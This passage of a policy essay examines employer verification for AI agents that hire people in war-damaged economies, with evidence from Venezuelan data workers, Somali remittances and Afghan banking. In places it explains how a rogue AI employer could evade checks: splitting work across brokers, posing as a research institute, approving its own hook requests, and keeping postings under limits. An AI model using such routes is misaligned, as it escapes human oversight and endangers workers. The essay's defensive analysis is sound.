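Payment tracing fails similarly. The client's bank records one payment of $1,250, and the trader's bank records its receipt. A direct bank transfer would carry the client's details, but only as far as Cairo. The employer in the earlier example, with $10,000 and 400 workers, also becomes much harder to spot, because it could use eight brokers with 50 workers each. Paying eight freelancers is an ordinary expense, whereas a bank might question a customer who paid 400 strangers.

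The other two defenses would reach only the trader. He might see the agent's identifier and could report a suspicious client, but he also has the most to lose by doing so. The photographers would need a reporting line that accepts complaints about a relative, such as a cousin, as well as about a client.

An investigation after harm has a better chance of succeeding. The photographer knows her cousin personally, and he knows the trader, so she can give the police more than a display name. They could then go from the trader to the platform, and from the platform to the client. The cash payments are the weak links, because the people involved can deny them and there may be no receipt to prove otherwise. She may also be unwilling to name a relative, particularly to whichever army controls her town.

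A platform can't treat every order of this kind as suspicious, because honest organisations also depend on local intermediaries. Egemi and McLean worked with researchers in Sudan, who asked people about checkpoints, transport costs and who controls each market. Aid agencies need the same information to deliver food. An AI agent could therefore pose as a research institute without inventing a strange cover story.

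Brokers have drawbacks for the employer, however. The trader could photograph five stations from ten angles and keep most of the money, and a client on another continent would struggle to prove it. An agent could look for duplicate pictures and compare location tags, but it would know much less about the work than the trader. Each intermediary also takes a cut, and someone in the chain may ask what the pictures are for.

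### Venezuelans who labelled data for AI companies

Venezuela is the best-documented example of remote digital employers recruiting in a collapsed economy. From the late 2010s, hundreds of thousands of people there signed up to label data for training AI systems, for instance by drawing boxes around pedestrians in street videos. They badly needed dollars and usually knew very little about their clients. The employers were ordinary companies rather than rogue AIs, however, and war did not cause Venezuela's crisis.

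Low wages and high inflation help explain why Venezuelans need data work. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024), which draws on interviews with 38 data workers, cites a 2021 university survey that found a minimum wage below $20 a month, and reports that inflation reached 2,348% that year. In Posada's *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, a retired oil worker says that her monthly pension would not buy half a dozen eggs. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that data work was the main source of income for three quarters of Venezuelan data workers.

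At first many workers found the platforms themselves or through friends. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) reports that about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, by mid-2018, and made up 75% of their workforces. Oskarina Fuentes, an engineering student, joined another platform, Appen, because friends told her it actually paid. Scale AI then began to recruit more actively for its platform Remotasks, using referral codes and social media advertisements. In 2020 it created a page just for Venezuelans and invited them to a programme with hourly pay. The training material for one project included an animation of a woman showering in dollar bills.

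The pay was low and could vary widely. Scale AI told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelan workers earned a little over 90 cents an hour on average. The magazine's reporter in Venezuela earned 11 cents for two hours, including a tutorial. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes a father and his 13-year-old son who earned $20 in a day from one kind of task in December 2020. The task disappeared early the next year, and their income fell below the $5 a week their platform required for a payout.

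Venezuelan workers still had to convert their pay into bolivars. Remotasks first paid through PayPal and later through AirTM, a digital wallet in which users swap balances with each other. Workers often moved the money to another wallet with lower fees, then sold it to a local broker, who sent bolivars to their bank accounts. The exchange rate changed quickly. One worker, Katherine, said a dollar was worth about 2,800 bolivars at nine in the morning and 3,000 by one in the afternoon. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found that these intermediaries included formal companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers.

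The payment services checked identities. AirTM, for example, used software to compare a selfie with an official document. But one of the workers Posada interviewed had no passport and used a wallet in his cousin's name. The rest of the family later shared an AirTM account that the cousin had received for a government health subsidy. Several people could also work through one platform account. In one household, a couple worked on two computers, and three of their four children took over while they rested or cooked lunch. Posada concludes that even the platforms probably did not know how many people worked for them.

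This is good evidence for half of the broker mechanism, that a verified account can be used to pay people whom neither the platform nor the wallet company has identified. It does not show one person secretly hiring 50 others, and a survey across a war zone is much harder to organise than sharing a computer with a teenage son.

Workers checked each other more carefully than they could check their clients. Some joined private groups that charged $3 to $5 a month and offered access to trusted currency traders. Applicants had to provide an identity document, a home address and referees, and the administrators checked the details against Venezuela's electoral records. Bot Populi's *Platforms and the risk of precarity* calls these groups the most effective form of worker organisation to emerge around the platforms. When one member paid for accounts that never arrived, the group used the seller's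 details to find her. She had lost electricity, and the buyer got his money back.

Nothing comparable existed for clients. Fuentes saw a task title, a price and an anonymised client number, and sometimes no instructions. One client showed her a satellite image of a forest with a key that read "tree" and "not trees". She couldn't tell whether the picture would help a conservation group or an army, and her main worry was that the platform kept rejecting her answers. Her online group kept a list of client numbers to avoid, based on how harshly the clients graded. Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), an interview with Posada, reports that most of the workers didn't know whom they were working for or to what end.

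The secrecy has mattered outside Venezuela too. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, recounts an investigation that found African gig workers had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen, one of the suppliers to a secret unit called Big Safari. Appen presumably knew a fair amount about its customer, so a client check could have succeeded completely without the workers learning whom their work was for.

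Venezuelans have since become less important to the industry. Scale AI closed the hourly programme in April 2021 and told workers it had been an experiment. Many said they never received their final pay, although the company said its records showed nothing outstanding. At the time of the interviews for *Where does AI come from?*, one platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in international projects, partly because of complaints about quality. Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, and Scale AI later admitted that Kenyan workers had not received the notice it said it had given them.

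The platforms now look for more qualified people. According to Infobae's summary of an essay Posada published in November 2026, Scale AI's platform Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors and up to $7.50 for Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. Outlier's terms still let it close an account immediately for any reason, in the same words Remotasks used in 2021. In a Californian case over unpaid wages, Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting fault, but the judge had not given final approval by 17 November.

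Low-paid online tasks are still available. AFP (2025) found Fuentes in Medellín, Colombia, working for five platforms at between 5 and 25 cents a task. Many people in Venezuela know how to find remote work, pass a platform's tests and use a digital balance to buy groceries. A less scrupulous employer could use those skills, and its recruits would already know how to work for an anonymous client.

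### What holds a remote employer back

Venezuela was unusually well suited to this kind of work. Before the crisis, the state had given away laptops and subsidised electricity and internet access, and families were still using them. Florian Schmidt, a researcher who studied the industry, told MIT Technology Review that it depended on "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure". He expected another country in crisis to take Venezuela's place, but a country at war may lack the infrastructure.

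Even Sudan's successful banking app, Bankak, often fails. Sudan Tribune's *Banking App Outages Paralyze Sudan Markets Ahead of Eid* (2026) describes shoppers in May who had no cash, could not use Bankak, and went home with nothing. Other banks have apps, but Dabanga's *Bankak outages disrupt Sudan’s digital payments and markets* quotes an expert saying that the platforms still communicate poorly with each other. In Afghanistan, the Taliban cut off internet access nationwide for about two days in September 2025. During such a shutdown, an AI agent that needed a reply within the hour would have to wait or hire elsewhere.

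Physical errands are harder still. In March 2025 there were 45 checkpoints on the 170 kilometres of road between El Geneina and Nyala, and guards at many of them demanded money. A worker paid $25 to carry a parcel along that road would probably lose money. One who photographed fuel stations might have to explain the pictures to a soldier, and it would be dangerous to say that a client had asked for them.

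Armed groups also trace payments. The New Arab reports that the RSF monitors people who use Bankak and has jailed state employees, claiming that they received salaries from the government in Port Sudan through the app. Al-Shabaab ordered phone companies to stop mobile internet services in its territory in 2014. A remote employer's payments would attract the attention of such groups fairly quickly, and a commander who wants a share has more reason than most officials to find out where the money comes from.

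These obstacles probably limit how many people an AI could hire more than they prevent hiring altogether. Abay, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026) found that aid organisations can deliver digital cash transfers even in active conflict zones in Sudan, and an employer could use some of the same channels. The employer could also pay the commander to act as a broker. He would have men to send, control over the checkpoints and perhaps a Starlink terminal, and the workers would be unable to refuse.

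### What each defense needs

Some of the requirements for employer verification lie outside the collapsed economy. If a client claims to be a Delaware company, a platform can check the American register even if the one in Khartoum no longer works. The table therefore covers the worker's end, where a check would have to identify a local broker, trace the wage to the person who did the job, or warn that person. The ratings are rough judgements, and conditions can differ a lot between towns in the same country.

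| Defense | What it needs locally | Afghanistan | Sudan | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client check | Identity documents | Partly: fewer women have them | Partly: many of the poorest lack them | Partly: national scheme dates from 2023 |
| Client check | Company register | Partly: misses informal firms | Partly in army areas, unreliable in RSF areas | Partly: Somaliland runs its own |
| Agent identifier | Connectivity, so that workers can look up the agent | Partly: the Taliban can cut it off | Partly in army areas, mostly Starlink elsewhere | Partly: many places, but al-Shabaab restricts it |
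| Payment tracing | Formal payment to the final worker | Rarely: mostly cash and hawala | Partly in army areas, rarely elsewhere | Often: mobile money, with weaker proof of identity |
| Reporting line | Connectivity and an authority that workers trust | Rarely, especially for women | Rarely: each army controls its own area | Partly: elders in some places, no authority trusted nationwide |

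## What verification costs workers in poor and war-damaged countries

In a country like Sudan or Afghanistan, employer verification could cost a platform more than it earns there. The platform could then comply by leaving the country, and workers would lose income because of a rule meant for their employers. Gig platforms have little experience of such rules, so the best evidence comes from banks, which have had to check their customers for decades and have often responded by dropping customers.

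### When a check costs more than the job brings in

Checking an American client costs the same whether the client hires someone in Ohio or in Darfur. But to serve workers in a given country, the platform also has to find a company that will pay people there, screen payments against sanctions lists, and learn to recognise local documents, since some clients and most brokers will be local. It has to do most of this whether people there complete ten jobs a year or 10,000.

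Suppose a platform keeps 10% of each $25 job, a client check costs $5, and serving one more country costs $20,000 a year. These numbers are invented but not extreme. The platform earns $2.50 from a job, half the cost of checking the client who posted it.

| Jobs per client in a year | Fees | Left after the $5 check | Jobs needed to cover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | –$2.50 | Impossible |
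| 2 | $5 | $0 | Impossible |
| 4 | $10 | $5 | 16,000 |
| 20 | $50 | $45 | About 8,900 |

RentAHuman had completed just over 5,500 jobs worldwide by March 2026, so a site of that size would lose money in this country even if every client hired 20 times. Doubling the fee to 20% would cover the check on a client who hires once but leave nothing towards the $20,000. A $1,000 contract would bring in $100 at the original fee, so the check would hardly matter. Expensive checks therefore favour skilled freelancers with large contracts over people who do errands.

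Remittance prices follow a similar pattern. Stebunovs (2025), in *Clean Money, High Costs?*, found that sending $200 abroad cost 6.85% ($13.70) on average and sending $500 cost 4.38% ($21.90). Those prices fit a fixed charge of about $8 plus a little under 3% of the amount sent. At that rate, sending $25 would cost about $9, more than a third of the worker's pay. This estimate extrapolates well below $200, and compliance is only part of any fixed charge.

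Some companies also charge no fixed fee. *Essays on Remittances in Conflict-affected and Fragile States* (Mohamed, 2025) uses records from three Somali remittance companies that charged 5% on anything up to $3,000, so sending $25 would cost $1.25. A company that knows its customers and handles many small payments can evidently serve a poor country cheaply. But these companies needed banks themselves, and banks were not always willing to serve them.

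### Banks and the Somali remittance companies

A remittance company in Minneapolis or London collects cash from hundreds of senders and needs a bank account to move it abroad. According to Mohamed, banks began closing or restricting Somali companies' accounts in the United States in 2012, in Britain in 2013, and in Canada and Scandinavia mostly in 2018 and 2019. The banks feared that some of the money would reach terrorists and found it easier to drop the companies than to assess each one, a practice called de-risking. Inter-American Dialogue reported that US banks closed Somali companies' accounts at nearly twice the rate of Latin American ones, often without giving a reason.

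Somalis had good reason to worry because they relied on remittances, which Oxfam's *Hanging by a Thread* put at about $1.3 billion a year, or 25% to 45% of the economy. Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut* describes a blind old man in Hargeisa whose only income was $50 a month from a relative in the United States. The closures first affected traders who moved thousands of dollars at a time.

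Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector* found that legal transfers continued despite fears of a collapse, mainly because the companies adapted. Mohamed cites a central bank figure of $2.2 billion for 2023. Mohamed also found that when banks in Canada and Norway closed the companies' accounts, individual senders sent about 8% less money and made about 3% fewer transfers in the month of the closure. The amounts had recovered by the third month but were lower again by the sixth.

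It is hard to say how much of that fall the closures caused. Senders were already sending less in the months before, and the Canadian closure coincided with a fall in the Canadian dollar. The records also leave out money sent by other routes, so the amount reaching families in Somalia may have fallen by less than 8%.

The damage to tracing is clearer, because remittance companies without bank accounts had to carry banknotes. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies* describes couriers taking cash overseas, often to the Gulf, and intermediaries that use a larger company's transfer system under looser rules. British banks' caution about money laundering helped make the money harder to trace. A strict employer check could also make wages harder to trace if platforms left and local brokers took over the hiring.

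### Afghanistan after August 2021

Payments to Afghanistan show how expensive a single check can become. Moret (2022), in *Life and Death*, interviewed 26 specialists for the Norwegian Refugee Council in the months after the Taliban took power. One said that some large international banks were using up to 50 staff on any one transaction to Afghanistan. This claim is secondhand and describes an extreme period, but it helps explain why many banks decided the business wasn't worth the trouble. Some refused payments for smaller charities because registering the charities took too long, while at least one large charity moved more than $10 million through a British bank.

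These aid organisations had audited accounts and known donors, and governments wanted the money to arrive. Devex's *Sanctions and banks make it a struggle to get money into Afghanistan* reports that the US government was dissatisfied with the banks but could not force them to take part. An aid worker quoted in the article understood the banks' position, because the work was hard, unprofitable and risky for their reputations. Banks have much less reason to handle a $25 payment to a freelancer in Kabul.

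But customer checks were only one cause of the crisis. Donors had stopped most funding, the central bank was paralysed, and Afghan banks had run short of banknotes, so a transfer that passed every check could still arrive at a branch with no cash. Employer verification alone would not have such drastic effects.

According to Devex, most charities turned to hawala brokers, who charged up to 10% a transfer. Others tried crypto. Fortune (2022) describes a brokerage in Herat that sent dollars through hawala to contacts abroad and received stablecoins and other tokens in return, months before the Taliban banned the trade. Four years later, formal payments had not recovered. International Crisis Group's *A Precarious Lifeline?* (2025) cites a survey in which 2% of women-led businesses used bank transfers, 31% used hawala and 67% used cash.

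### Prices, grey lists and the 2025 reforms

Studies of many countries suggest that stricter rules raise costs for some countries and lower them for others. Stebunovs examined remittance prices from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that strong law enforcement makes transfers cheaper for most countries and more expensive for the riskiest. Enforcement lowers prices by making a country safer to deal with, but it also makes companies charge more for whatever risk remains.

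"Most" may be an overstatement for countries that receive money. Enforcement begins to raise prices at a risk score of about 5.7 in one version of the model and about 6.2 in another. The median score in the sample was 5.8, so a large share of receiving countries is near or above these thresholds. The study also uses a general rule-of-law index to measure enforcement, and its price data leave out companies that have left a country, so it could miss the worst kind of exclusion.

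Other studies examine FATF's grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, which freelancers with foreign clients depend on, while the number they sent did not change. Stebunovs found that prices fell for listed countries that made credible promises to reform and rose for those that didn't, which suggests that companies respond to more than the listing itself.

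FATF itself has tried to reduce exclusion. On 25 February 2025, it changed its first recommendation to better support financial inclusion, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates standards and consults on guidance to better promote financial inclusion* (2025). FATF then updated its guidance to encourage governments and companies to match their checks to the risk, so that more people could use formal finance. In *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, CGAP welcomes the guidance's statement that de-risking contradicts this approach. But CGAP says that some FATF standards, such as the one on payment information, are fixed rules, and that the guidance doesn't explain how to stop banks from applying them too cautiously. According to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*, FATF adopted a revised payment information rule at the same meeting as the guidance, but left some of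 CGAP's concerns unaddressed.

There is no good data yet on whether the 2025 changes have brought anyone back into the banking system. The changes encourage banks to be reasonable, but they don't make small customers profitable. The platform in the table would still lose money on a client who hires once, regardless of the guidance on proportionality.

### What remote work is worth in Gaza

Gaza offers the best recent evidence of what people lose when payment companies leave. Before the war, remote work let its many unemployed graduates earn money without crossing a border. Assafir Al-Arabi's *Shifts in Remote Work in Gaza* says that a programme run with Upwork trained more than 4,000 freelancers, and that by 2022 a full-time freelancer earned an average of $1,110 a month, over four times the local wage. Full-time freelancers were presumably among the most skilled, so a typical graduate would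 probably have earned less.

Online work in Gaza continued during the war, but on much worse terms. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A digital economy in crisis* describes an English teacher who spent six hours a day in a shared workspace on jobs from Upwork and earned about $200 a month. The Gleaner (2026) reports that thousands of Gazans are still registered on each of three sites, Upwork, Freelancer.com and the Arabic site Mostaql. One of these workers, a 44-year-old programmer, walks through bombed streets to find electricity and a stable connection.

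Workers could mostly still use the hiring platforms, and payment became the main obstacle. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, says that most large freelance platforms don't formally discriminate against Palestinians, but that intermediaries take a significant part of their earnings. Before the war, a designer who spoke to NoonPost could collect a client's money from a Western Union agent within minutes. Western Union then halted its service in Gaza. Ali (2026) writes that freelancers now rely on transfer offices, which typically keep 15% to 20%. That would leave $160 to $170 of the teacher's $200.

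Some people lost access to money they had already earned. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Criticism against Wise and Payoneer for freezing the accounts of Palestinians* reports that a dozen people in one network of tech workers had their accounts blocked in the three weeks after 7 October 2023. None received a reason, and few had regained access two months later. The network included roughly 400 Palestinians and a wider circle of alumni, so the blocks were not universal, though other members may not have reported theirs.

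Risk and cost don't explain every refusal. PayPal works in Yemen, which has also been at war, but has refused customers with addresses in Gaza and the West Bank while serving Israeli settlers in the West Bank, according to TRT World's *How PayPal's 'digital discrimination' is stifling the Palestinian economy*. A cheaper check might not change that. Comparable earnings figures for freelancers in Yemen and Syria are hard to find, so it is unclear whether remote work pays as well there as it did in Gaza.

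Online work is nearly the only paid work left for some Afghan women. A woman who worked from Kabul for a foreign organisation told Radio Azadi that it was "the only way we can earn an income", according to RFE/RL's *Taliban's Internet Ban Threatens Afghan Women's Livelihoods And Education*. But another woman, who sells goods online, says in Global Issues' *Left with Few Options* (2024) that she would stop if she could find a job paying 5,000 afghanis (about $70) a month.

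### Who else might read the records

The woman who spoke to Radio Azadi used a pseudonym. An employer check that was traceable to her would require her real name, and somebody would have to store it.

In August 2021, the Taliban captured devices and took over government systems that held fingerprints, iris scans and personal details of Afghans who had worked with the previous government or foreign forces. One of these systems handled pay for the army and police. It was meant partly to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who didn't exist, so it was a kind of employment verification. MIT Technology Review reported that year that the system held about half a million records, with details of recruits' relatives and the elders who had vouched for them. Those details could help someone find a soldier's relatives.

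It is much less clear how the Taliban have used this data. Former members of the security forces have described fingerprint and iris checks during detention, but little public evidence ties a particular database to a particular arrest or killing. Neighbours could also tell the Taliban who had worked for the government. Even so, the people in the database had no way to remove their records once the government fell.

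Employment records can also become dangerous when the law changes. The Taliban banned women from working for non-governmental organisations in December 2022, according to International Crisis Group, and extended the ban to the UN the following year. The ban turned a charity's ordinary payroll list of female staff into a list of people breaking the rules.

The danger to workers varies between the four defenses. A client check mainly stores details about the employer, which a platform can keep abroad. Payment tracing and reporting lines are riskier because they store details about the worker, and a report of a suspicious job might also name her relatives. Deleting records early would protect her but leave investigators with nothing to follow if the job turned out to be part of a crime, so a platform can't fully meet both needs with one retention period.

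### What workers lose without checks

Bad employers also endanger these workers, and being cheated hurts people with little money the most. The job offers that led workers to scam compounds and to the front in Ukraine did far more harm than the loss of a freelance contract would. A check that stopped even a few such offers could justify many $5 fees.

Whether checks save workers more in ordinary wage theft than they cost depends on how common the theft is. Suppose the client from the earlier example hires four times, so that the $5 check adds $1.25 to each job, and the worker bears that cost through lower pay. If the check prevents half of all failures to pay for a $25 job, workers benefit on average only when more than one job in ten would otherwise go unpaid. If the client hires 20 times, the check costs 25 cents a job and the threshold falls to one job in 50. Platforms that hold the client's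 money in escrow should already have less non-payment, so wage theft alone is a weaker reason for checks there.

A stricter rule also doesn't necessarily reduce the worst abuses. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny found that detection of money laundering rose by 37% after FATF evaluated countries' controls, but they found no measurable effect on human trafficking. Their study concerns financial rules rather than checks on employers, and trafficking is hard to measure, so it doesn't prove that employer checks would fail. But it is a reason to ask for evidence that a check protects workers before accepting that it will exclude some of them.

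### Does exclusion help a hidden employer?

Badly designed verification could plausibly help the employers it is meant to stop. Honest companies obey a platform's decision to leave a country, and their lawyers may forbid them to pay people there through hawala. A hidden employer would ignore both limits. Suppose workers in a town see 95 honest remote offers and five dishonest ones each month. If four fifths of the honest clients leave and all the dishonest ones find another route, 19 honest offers and five dishonest ones remain, so the dishonest share rises from 5% to about 21%.

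The workers would also be poorer and more used to collecting pay from a transfer office or a cousin, so an offer to pay that way would be less likely to put them off.

However, exclusion also hinders hidden employers. If a platform leaves the country, an AI agent can't recruit there through it and has to find a broker who speaks the language and won't keep the money. The agent would also pay the same 10% or 20% to transfer wages. If it wanted 400 photographs quickly, it might well recruit in a country with working payment systems instead. Exclusion probably reduces mass recruitment from a distance but leaves people more exposed to recruiters who already have local contacts.

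There is no direct evidence for either effect. International Crisis Group reports that economic hardship has led some Afghans to join militant groups, which supports the idea that people who lose their income become easier to recruit. But it attributes the hardship to a stagnant economy, natural disasters and the forced return of migrants, and doesn't isolate the effect of losing access to banks. The research on Somali remittances and grey-listed countries measures payments and prices but not recruitment. A researcher could compare reports of suspicious job offers before and after a platform left a country, but only if someone had collected such reports before it left.

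## Checks that do not need a working local state

Employers can be checked in a collapsed economy without going through its government. Developers and software companies abroad can restrict an AI agent before it contacts a worker. Inside the country, workers can turn to a person or organization they already trust, such as a money dealer or an aid agency. The restrictions abroad add almost nothing to the cost of serving poor countries, because they work the same way for a worker in Darfur as for one in Ohio. But they depend on whoever builds and runs the agent cooperating.

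### Training agents to ask before they hire

Hadfield and colleagues propose training agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly allows it. This would close some routes to workers whom banks don't serve. For example, RentHuman, a service listed in Glama's directory of connectors for AI agents, lets an agent pick a worker in Russia, approve a photo and pay at once in the stablecoin USDT. An agent with the proposed training would have to ask its user first. But it could still pay a broker in Cairo by bank transfer, so the rule would limit hiring only a little.

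A rule about hiring itself would cover both routes. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, comes close to one. An agent must agree with its user on what it may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. It may not acquire resources or create sub-agents without authorisation. If it delegates work, any third parties must keep to the same limits and obey a request to stop. A hired photographer is presumably a third party, although the document doesn't mention hiring people.

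The gap matters because permission to hire can be implicit. When Andon Labs put Luna in charge of a shop, for example, the job implied hiring staff. A clearer rule would require the agent to tell its user whom it wants to hire, why, and at what total cost, and then wait for an answer. Developers have already trained agents to do something similar with purchases. OpenAI's safety report on its o3 Operator agent lists a confirmation before each transaction, and a company spokesperson told Sherwood News in 2025 that ChatGPT's agent mode asked permission for online purchases and refused banking tasks.

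The best argument for a hiring rule is that it doesn't require the agent to recognise harmful jobs, which agents do badly. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested how agents that operate a phone respond to instructions to misuse it. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large open-source model, refused only 2.2% of the tasks at the first step. GPT-5.4-medium did best, refusing 51.3% of harassment tasks and 41.7% of online fraud tasks. The other commercial agents noticed open threats but rarely reacted when an ordinary action hid the harm. Agents refused more often once they were carrying out a task, but a request to photograph a fuel station may look ordinary throughout.

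Human workers have the same difficulty. In its guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic argues that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, so enough refusals could stop them. It wants Claude to refuse as one of these "many hands". Refusals could also stop an AI without a body, since it needs many hands too. But a photographer who knows only about one fuel station has no reason to refuse, and neither does an agent that has been given only that part of the job.

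Like the training against crypto, a hiring rule offers little protection against a misaligned agent. It is much more useful with an ordinary agent that would hire people because nobody told it not to.

### Approval hooks in the connecting software

Software outside the model can enforce a rule that the model ignores. Many agents reach marketplaces through the Model Context Protocol. The marketplace's server gives the agent a list of tools, such as profile search and job posting. When the agent chooses a tool, the program running the agent sends the request to the server. An approval hook, in either the program or the server, holds certain requests until a person approves them.

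Mehta and Deshkumar propose hooks in both the marketplace and the connecting software. The marketplace would ask for human approval when a posting exceeded a set price or number of workers, or belonged to a risky category. The connecting software would block high-risk marketplace requests without approval, even if the marketplace had no such policy. In their data, one account using names including "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. A hook would have alerted the programmer, who may not have known about the postings.

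However, limits on single postings are easy to stay under. Excluding two joke offers, 37.5% of the RentAHuman postings paid less than $10, and 50 postings for one worker each might never trigger a limit on group size. The hook should count everyone an account has hired that week. It should also show the approver all the jobs together, because *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters on these marketplaces have to account for how harmless-looking steps combine.

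The Model Context Protocol does not require anyone to install a hook. Its specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool request, but "should" marks only a recommendation in technical standards, so a developer can leave the human out and still comply. Developers have had less technical reason to do so since July 2026. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that the current version lets an agent pause for approval without keeping a connection open. The server replies that it needs more input, and the agent's program later sends the request again with the answer attached. A hiring request could therefore wait overnight for a person's decision.

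The answer in that exchange comes from a program controlled by whoever runs the agent, so a rogue agent running on its own could supply the approval itself. Sending the question to the account owner's phone, outside the agent's control, would be safer. But the marketplace would then need to know who the owner is, which again requires the client check, and a front person could still approve everything.

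### How carefully people approve

An honest user may approve everything too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the company also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An employer who approved 50 hires one at a time would reach that number of requests by the last hire.

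An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result, and the testers were not protecting their own code. The figure also may not carry over to hiring, because a command that deletes a database is clearly dangerous, while the danger of the request for a photograph depends on why the client wants it.

Asking users to approve a whole hiring plan may work better than asking them to approve each request separately. According to the company's figures, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, compared with 3% of single requests. They may just find more to disagree with in a plan, but a hiring plan would also contain information that is missing from the separate requests. A plan to photograph 50 fuel stations along a road looks odder than a request to photograph one. OpenAI's Model Spec also warns that constant questions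 could teach users to confirm out of habit.

Developers could also report what happens after approval. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers publish "model deployment cards", perhaps quarterly, on how their models behave in use. The suggested contents don't include hiring, but a developer could add how often its agents tried to hire people and how often users refused. Those figures would be better evidence than a marketplace's sign-up figures.

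### People whom workers already trust

Whoever does a local check must have information the worker lacks. Brokers, money dealers, relatives abroad and aid agencies could all help, but none of them has the job of checking whether an AI system is behind an employer, so the evidence comes from what they already do.

A broker can ask more than any worker can. The trader in Cairo who takes a job photographing 50 fuel stations sees the whole list, and he can ask the client why it wants the photographs. But asking would risk his $250 profit, and a plausible answer about fuel prices might satisfy him. A platform could improve his incentives by paying him for his time on any job he reports and abandons. It could also require him to name his subcontractors, but he might then stop using the platform.

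Hawala dealers are in a weaker position. A dealer often knows his regular customers personally and can ask about a new one. But in the fuel station example, he would see one transfer of $1,000 to the trader's relatives, not 50 wage payments. Customers also pay him for speed and discretion, so he would lose business to other dealers if he questioned every transfer. He could more easily refuse customers whom other dealers had warned him about, but someone would have to give the dealers reliable names.

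Relatives abroad have an advantage over both, because they can contact the employer where it claims to be. A cousin in Minneapolis can look up a Delaware company, phone its office and find out whether anyone there has heard of the job. Diaspora associations could do this for people without relatives abroad. Sudanese associations could also pass warnings to the Emergency Response Rooms, neighbourhood volunteer groups in Sudan that run communal kitchens, partly with money from Sudanese abroad. This would add to the volunteers' risks, since both sides in the war have detained some of them.

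Trust alone is a poor check. Many survivors of the scam compounds heard about the job from acquaintances, some of whom were only repeating what a recruiter had told them. The Venezuelan data workers' groups did better because they checked people's documents. A diaspora association would have to phone the company as well as ask whether anyone knows the recruiter.

Aid agencies already answer calls from people who don't trust local officials. In 2018, agencies in Afghanistan set up Awaaz, a free telephone line for questions and complaints about aid. Its operators could also take questions about job offers. Swindlers often advertise fake jobs in the agencies' names, and those offers would be the easiest to check. Checking other employers would be riskier. Armed groups let aid workers through partly because the workers stay neutral, and a commander who learns that an agency collects information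 about who pays whom may treat its staff as spies. A service that checks an employer when a worker asks, and doesn't keep her name, would be safer than one that goes looking for suspicious employers.

### Lighter identification for small wages

Workers can't use traceable payments if they can't open an account, so several countries allow accounts with simple checks and low limits. In India, a person without official documents can open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint. The holder may keep at most 50,000 rupees (roughly $600) in it and withdraw up to 10,000 rupees a month.

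A similar account could replace some of the cash in Sudan or Afghanistan. An elder or an aid agency could vouch for the holder, and the bank would have a record of a $20 wage that is now recorded only in a dealer's ledger, if at all. But Indian banks are not allowed to credit money from abroad to a small account until the holder produces full identification. That is a sensible precaution against money laundering, but it also blocks wages sent from abroad to remote workers who lack that identification.

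Low limits wouldn't stop a hidden employer from paying $20 wages, so it would be better to relax the check on the worker and keep the full check on the sender. The bank abroad or the wallet company would identify the sender, and the worker's bank would accept a small payment only with that information attached. This makes it somewhat less certain who received the wage, but that matters less when the purpose is to find the employer.

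Even a light record could endanger an Afghan woman who works against the Taliban's rules, so she should still have the option of cash.

### Cash aid and the ability to refuse

The other measures help someone recognise a bad offer, while cash aid could help her turn it down. No studies have examined whether cash aid protects people from AI employers, but researchers have studied whether money and jobs keep people out of armed groups.

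In the 2023 edition of the UN Development Programme's *Journey to Extremism in Africa*, based on interviews in eight countries, a quarter of voluntary recruits to extremist groups gave job opportunities as their main reason for joining. Recruits may, however, give interviewers the reason that sounds most forgivable. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen, Felter and Shapiro, 2011) found that areas of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment didn't have more insurgent attacks on the government, and if anything had fewer, possibly because people there would sell information to the government for less money.

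The most relevant experiment is *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016), which studied former fighters in Liberia who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. Some, chosen at random, were offered farm training, counselling and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme, they earned more from farming than the others and spent fewer hours on illegal work. They had also shown less interest in recruiters for the war in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. Some of the men did not receive their supplies and were told to expect cash later instead. These men reduced their involvement most. The expected cash seems to have mattered more than aid already received because the men could still lose it.

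A single cash payment can fail to win lasting support. In *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020) gave 2,597 young people in Kandahar job training, $75 in cash, both or neither. Cash alone briefly raised support for the government, but then left support for the Taliban higher than before. Training alone raised earnings but barely changed loyalties. Both together raised support for the government for at least eight months. The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show who would have taken up arms.

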